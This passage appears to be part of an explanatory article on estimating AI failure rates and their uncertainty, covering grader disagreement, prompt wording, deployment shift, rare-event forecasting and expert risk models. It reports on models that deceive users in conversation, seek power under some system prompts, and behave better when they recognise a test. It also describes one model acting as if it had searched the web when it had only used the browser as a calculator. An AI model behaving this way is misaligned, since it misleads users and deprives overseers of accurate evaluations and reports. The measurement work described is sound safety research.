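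The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of reusing one model's grader calibration for another model. He measures graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored .38 on answers from one model and .09 on answers from another. Using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Evaluators who compare a new model with an old one therefore need human marks for both.

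Close agreement between the grader and people does not rule out false findings either. Arawjo found that on pass/fail data, higher agreement made false findings less common but did not eliminate them. On 1-to-5 ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was .80 to .90 by most measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect.

### What developers report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. In their guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology now ask evaluators for confidence intervals. André and colleagues note that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration goes further, requiring companies to report confidence intervals with the performance of AI-enabled medical devices.

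AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests at release. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an index of general capability of 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. To calculate the interval, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This may make the interval too narrow. If the index were a simple average, the refitted results would vary only half as much as averages over fresh sets of benchmarks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's overall alignment risk as "very low", which is a judgment rather than a rate, so a reader can't put an interval around it.

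OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. It also reports that robustness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Robustness reached 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. The text gives no interval or number of attempts for the robustness figures. If 99.99% means one failure in 10,000 attempts, the exact 90% range for the failure rate is about 5 in a million to 5 in 10,000. The range could be wider because an automated attacker generated the attempts, and many may be variations on the same idea.

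OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of that comparison depends on the number of flags. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol had 20, and the flags were independent, the 90% interval for the ratio would run from about .26 to .95. With 100 and 200 flags, it would run from about .41 to .61.

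OpenAI built some of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates from those tests do not represent average use. In a note added a few days after publication, it also says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

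## Uncertainty that more AI trials do not remove

Suppose a model fails 3 times in 10,000 runs, a rate of .0003. The sampling interval has an error factor (EF) of 3.1. If the developer runs the test a million times and counts 300 failures, the EF falls to 1.1. The developer then knows very precisely how often this version of the model fails these tasks, as judged by this grader. But users will bring other tasks, and the developer may soon replace the model.

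In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much a failure rate shifts when one of these things changes. They mostly reported pairs of rates, and the ratio between the two roughly indicates how much to widen the uncertainty range. The ratio between the highest and lowest of many rates overstates the EF, which is only the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median.

### Graders and prompts

Evaluators usually write one set of instructions for the grader and don't vary it. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with each version. The answers were six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

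| Model that gave the answers | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Ratio | EF from the spread of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last column treats the 12 versions as a random sample of the instructions an evaluator might have written. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as whether the instructions called the grader a "seasoned" specialist or a "senior" evaluator. Across the 12 versions, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points for requests about copyrighted text and not at all for harassment.

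Zhang had no human marks, so the experiment cannot show which version was closest to the truth. An evaluator who has human marks can correct the grader's average error, which moves the centre of the band. The evaluator is still uncertain whether the correction holds for new tasks and new models.

Changing the grader itself can matter more. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested three models at Microsoft for deception in conversations with a user simulated by another language model. They collected 120 conversations per model, and each of the three models then graded all 360. The table gives the share of conversations that each grader marked as deceptive.

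| Model under test | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.7 | Graded by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

The rate for Opus 4.7 varies by a factor of about 36 between graders, although the lowest figure is based on a single conversation. The graders also disagree about which model is the most honest. Even when two graders report similar totals, they can disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 flagged nearly the same share of GPT-5.5's conversations, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them flagged. When GPT-5.5 graded the same conversations five more times, the share it flagged stayed between 17% and 19%, so repeating the grading with the same model would not have revealed these disagreements.

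The measured rate also depends on the prompts. It fell from 18% to under 10% when GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 as the simulated user. In the original conversations, it was 23% when the user started from a false premise and 13% when the user asked the model to account for itself. Fogliato and colleagues found that rerunning the same scenarios gave rates between 13% and 18%, so part of these differences is sampling noise.

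Failure rates for single requests can be far more sensitive to wording than averages are. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some averages change little. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that telling GPT-5.2 to stay grounded and admit uncertainty lowered the share of its reasoning with errors by only 4 percentage points, to about one case in five.

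### How hard the evaluator tried

Many safety tests ask each question once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first taking each model's most predictable answer to each request and then sampling 10,000 answers. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 samples. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, an increase of about 60 times.

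Both figures are correct. The first applies to a user who asks once, and the second to an attacker who can automate requests. If a request has a .0003 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The definition of the failure rate should therefore include the number of attempts, and widening the uncertainty range is a poor substitute.

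Effort also includes the conditions an evaluator thinks to test. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that committed no violations as chatbots committed some once they could use tools. The measured chatbot rate was zero, so multiplying it by any factor would not have predicted this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on a mixture that included insecure code. They gave more misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding context, such as a code template, than they did on the standard test questions.

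Hard tests can also overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. The tool experiments deliberately combined ambiguity, pressure to get results and authority to act, which everyday users rarely encounter together. An evaluator who uses the rate from such a test as a forecast will usually be too pessimistic.

### New versions and real use

The best evidence on both comes from OpenAI, whose researchers could compare forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader marked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the same grader marked the newer model's real conversations after its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, between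 August 2025 and March 2026.

In the real conversations, failure rates for nine kinds of disallowed content rose or fell by factors of 1.0 to 17.9 across three version updates. The median factor was 1.5, and 24 of the 27 changes were no larger than 3.3. A developer who assumes that a new version will fail as often as the old one should therefore add a component with an EF of about 3.3. The factor of 17.9 was for extremist content, which rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. Rates that low rest on few observed cases, so some of the change is probably chance.

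The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. Across the models, they were off by an average factor of 1.75 when Williams and colleagues started from recent ChatGPT conversations, and 2.44 when they started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. If the errors are lognormal and centred on zero, the EFs are about 3 for the recent conversations and 4 to 6 for WildChat, depending on the type of average. These figures leave out most of the grader's error, because the same grader marked both sides of the comparison.

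The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

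Tools are harder to simulate, since a model may use files or services that have changed. In a test on coding tasks, a language model tried to tell simulated work from real work. It mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had the original code and records of past tool calls. So an evaluator can reduce deployment shift by making the test more realistic.

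These results apply to uses like those already on record. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and programmers who connect to the model directly, and they warn against extending the results to large changes in what a model can do. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that repeated the previous version's rates was about as accurate overall as the simulation, though the simulation was better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

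### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluation results could therefore fail to carry over to deployment. It may be impossible to keep a model from recognising some tests, because people are not yet likely to use it for the most dangerous tasks.

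Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. Most of its answers seemed to be based on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified simulated deployments as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

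Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

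A simple calculation bounds the effect on a failure rate. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, never fails those, and otherwise fails as often as it does in use. Then

real rate = measured rate / (1 − a)

The real rate is 1.8 times the measured one if *a* is 45.5%, and 100 times if *a* is 99%. These are extreme cases, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. But the same source reports that inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changes how often models act covertly, so the effect is real in at least some settings.

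If models behave better when they recognise a test, the effect can only make the measured failure rate too low. A lognormal component centred on the measured rate would wrongly spread the error equally in both directions. It is better to treat test recognition as a possible multiplier on the upper bound, or to reduce it with more realistic tests.

### Combining the components

If the sources of error are independent and roughly lognormal, their error factors combine as they do for a path with several human errors, by adding the squares of their logarithms. The table shows this calculation for the model with 3 failures in 10,000 runs. The sampling EF is calculated from the failure count. The other EFs are illustrative, though the evidence above makes them plausible.

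| Component | EF | (ln EF)² |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 3 failures in 10,000 runs | 3.1 | 1.28 |
| Grader | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Prompts | 2 | 0.48 |
| Deployment shift | 5 | 2.59 |
| Total | 8.4 | 4.5 |

The square root of 4.5 is about 2.12, and exp(2.12) is about 8.4. Dividing and multiplying the median of .0003 by 8.4 gives a band from .00004 to .0025. The mean is .0007. Sampling uncertainty alone would put the upper limit below .0008.

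With 300 failures in a million runs, the sampling EF falls to 1.1, but the total EF falls only to 6.1. Even an infinite number of runs would leave it at 6.0. If the developer kept the original 10,000 runs and made the test realistic enough to cut the EF for deployment shift from 5 to 2, the total would be 4.7. After the first few failures, the developer's money is better spent on making the test more realistic than on more runs.

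This method has the same weaknesses here as in human reliability analysis. The grader and shift errors are probably not independent, because a grader is likely to make its worst mistakes on the unfamiliar conversations that deployment brings. If the two errors always rose and fell together, they would act as one component with an EF of 7.5, and the total EF would be about 11. Double counting could instead make the total EF too large. Real users write different prompts from the evaluator's, so an EF for deployment shift measured on real conversations may already include most of the prompt component.

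The example also assumes that the developer deploys the version it tested. If the developer applied the result to the next version, with an EF of 3.3 for the change, the total EF would also be about 11.

### One rate for every copy

If people use this model a million times a day, the expected count is 690 failures a day, but the median is 300 and the band runs from about 36 to 2,500. All the copies have the same weights, so one unknown failure rate applies to every use, and the actual count will be much the same from one day to the next.

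A million different workers whose error rates followed the same distribution would also average 690 errors a day, but on nine days out of ten the count would be between about 650 and 730.

The shared rate also weakens the protection from having one copy check another. If both copies have the same unknown failure rate, the state-of-knowledge correlation makes the mean probability that both fail 5.3 times what it would be with independent estimates. The copies may also fail on the same tasks. If the model always fails on one task in a thousand, the chance that two copies both fail a random task is at least one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million that independent failures would give.

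Copies of the same model can behave differently because customers give them different instructions and tools. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs and personalities and found that some made a model much more likely to choose power-seeking options. Such differences mostly average out for a developer forecasting total failures across all customers. A hospital that uses one configuration needs the rate for that configuration, so its uncertainty range still has to include the variation between prompts.

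Common failures are easy to measure at scale. A developer who samples and grades real conversations can, within days, replace most of the forecast of how the failure rate will shift in deployment with a count of actual failures. But this does not help with a failure so harmful that even one case is unacceptable.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates without running millions of tests.

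A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that if p is the highest of these probabilities, −ln(−ln p) rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

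For example, suppose the top 1% of questions have an elicitation probability p of at least .001, and the top 0.1% have at least .01. Over this tenfold step, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third at each further tenfold step, the top 0.01% have a probability of at least .046 and the top 0.001% at least .13. The most effective question out of 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about one in eight, compared with one in a hundred for the best of a thousand.

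Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to make forecasts for up to 90,000 questions. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For lognormal errors, 72% within a factor of 10 corresponds to an EF of about 33, close to the widest in the THERP handbook. A simpler method fitted a lognormal to −ln p for all the questions, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, because a curve that fits the middle of the data can still be badly wrong about the tail.

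The forecasts assume that deployment questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. They extrapolate to more trials, which does not change the uncertainty from deployment shift.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change when they count failures. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

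A third approach divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The method keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats the selection. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so three stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate.

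Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than taking them from users, and their estimates changed substantially when they changed the procedure. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under one fixed distribution, and state that these are not the rates to expect in deployment.

Estimating how often a failure occurs is also easier than finding out what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples until enough real examples appear and then trains the model on them. This baseline works only if the behaviour is common enough to find by sampling.

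### Risk models built on experts' ranges

A failure rate is only one input to an estimate of harm, and nobody has counts for many of the others. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate such inputs from expert judgment, much as nuclear analysts do. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts also estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.

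Murray and colleagues fit beta distributions to the probabilities. For the other quantities they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution rescaled to lie between limits a and b, with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. They then combine these distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution of yearly damage.

Each repetition of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert puts the chance of success at .1 for each while another says .5. If each repetition uses one expert for all three steps, the attack's average chance of success is .063. If it draws an expert separately for each step, the average is .027, because some repetitions combine one expert's low estimates with the other's high ones. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation again, with the expert as the shared source.

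The ranges cover only the experts' uncertainty about average values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one kind, ransomware against smaller companies, and language models simulating experts made estimates for all nine kinds. In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, with a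 heavier tail.

The simulated experts' overconfidence also made some risks look lower, a problem familiar from plant risk calculations. For two kinds of attack, the model estimated that AI would reduce the total risk. This was partly because the language models expected current AI tools to slow skilled attackers down. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for attacks with AI than for those without it, and narrowing a skewed distribution lowers its mean. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

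### Four ways to report the extra uncertainty

One option is to publish a single combined band, such as .00004 to .0025 for the example. The best argument for this is that leaving out deployment shift amounts to giving it an EF of 1, which is certainly too low. A risk calculation also needs one distribution for each input, and the mean of that distribution depends on its full width.

The main objection to an EF of 5 for deployment shift is that it rests on judgment, as the handbook's factors did. Swain and Guttmann chose factors of 3, 5 and 10 without enough records to check them, and an evaluator who picks 5 because it sounds cautious is doing the same. The objection is strong for new uses and for rare, severe failures, but weaker for common misbehaviour in chat products, because Williams and colleagues forecast 20 rates and then observed them. A developer that publishes its forecasts and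 their errors can base its EF on those errors.

Another option is to report the sampling interval and, separately, the rate under each grader, type of user and level of effort. Fogliato and colleagues favour something close to this, plotting the result for every reasonable combination of choices. Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range across several wordings of the grader's instructions. Readers can then see which choices matter and whether one model beats another under all of them. A combined band would hide the graders' disagreement about whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 was more honest.

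Scenarios don't come with probabilities, however, so an analyst who needs a mean still has to weight them. An evaluator can also make a model look better or worse by choosing which scenarios to include.

A decision that depends only on whether a rate is below a limit needs only an upper bound, which also avoids the false precision of a median based on three failures. Williams and colleagues used an upper bound when they checked about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a true rate of about .003% would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only .5%. They allowed for up to ten such kinds, and concluded with 95% confidence that none exceeded .003%.

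That bound applies to the conversations they sampled and holds only if the audit missed nothing. Bounds also become needlessly high when analysts combine them carelessly. In the example, multiplying the upper sampling limit by 1.5, 2 and 5 gives .012, nearly five times the upper end of the combined band. If a developer reports only such bounds, users cannot tell a model that probably fails once in 100,000 runs from one that probably fails once in 100.

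The most cautious position is to give no failure rate for deployment when nobody can measure how it differs from the rate in testing. A model with a new ability has no past deployment to compare with, and if it recognises nearly every test, its measured rate may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Eshra and colleagues take this position and refuse to call their estimates deployment rates. People also tend to repeat a published number without its caveats, as they have with the handbook's .003.

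Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Without a stated range for the shift, they will probably rely on the test result and its sampling interval, and so treat the shift as zero.
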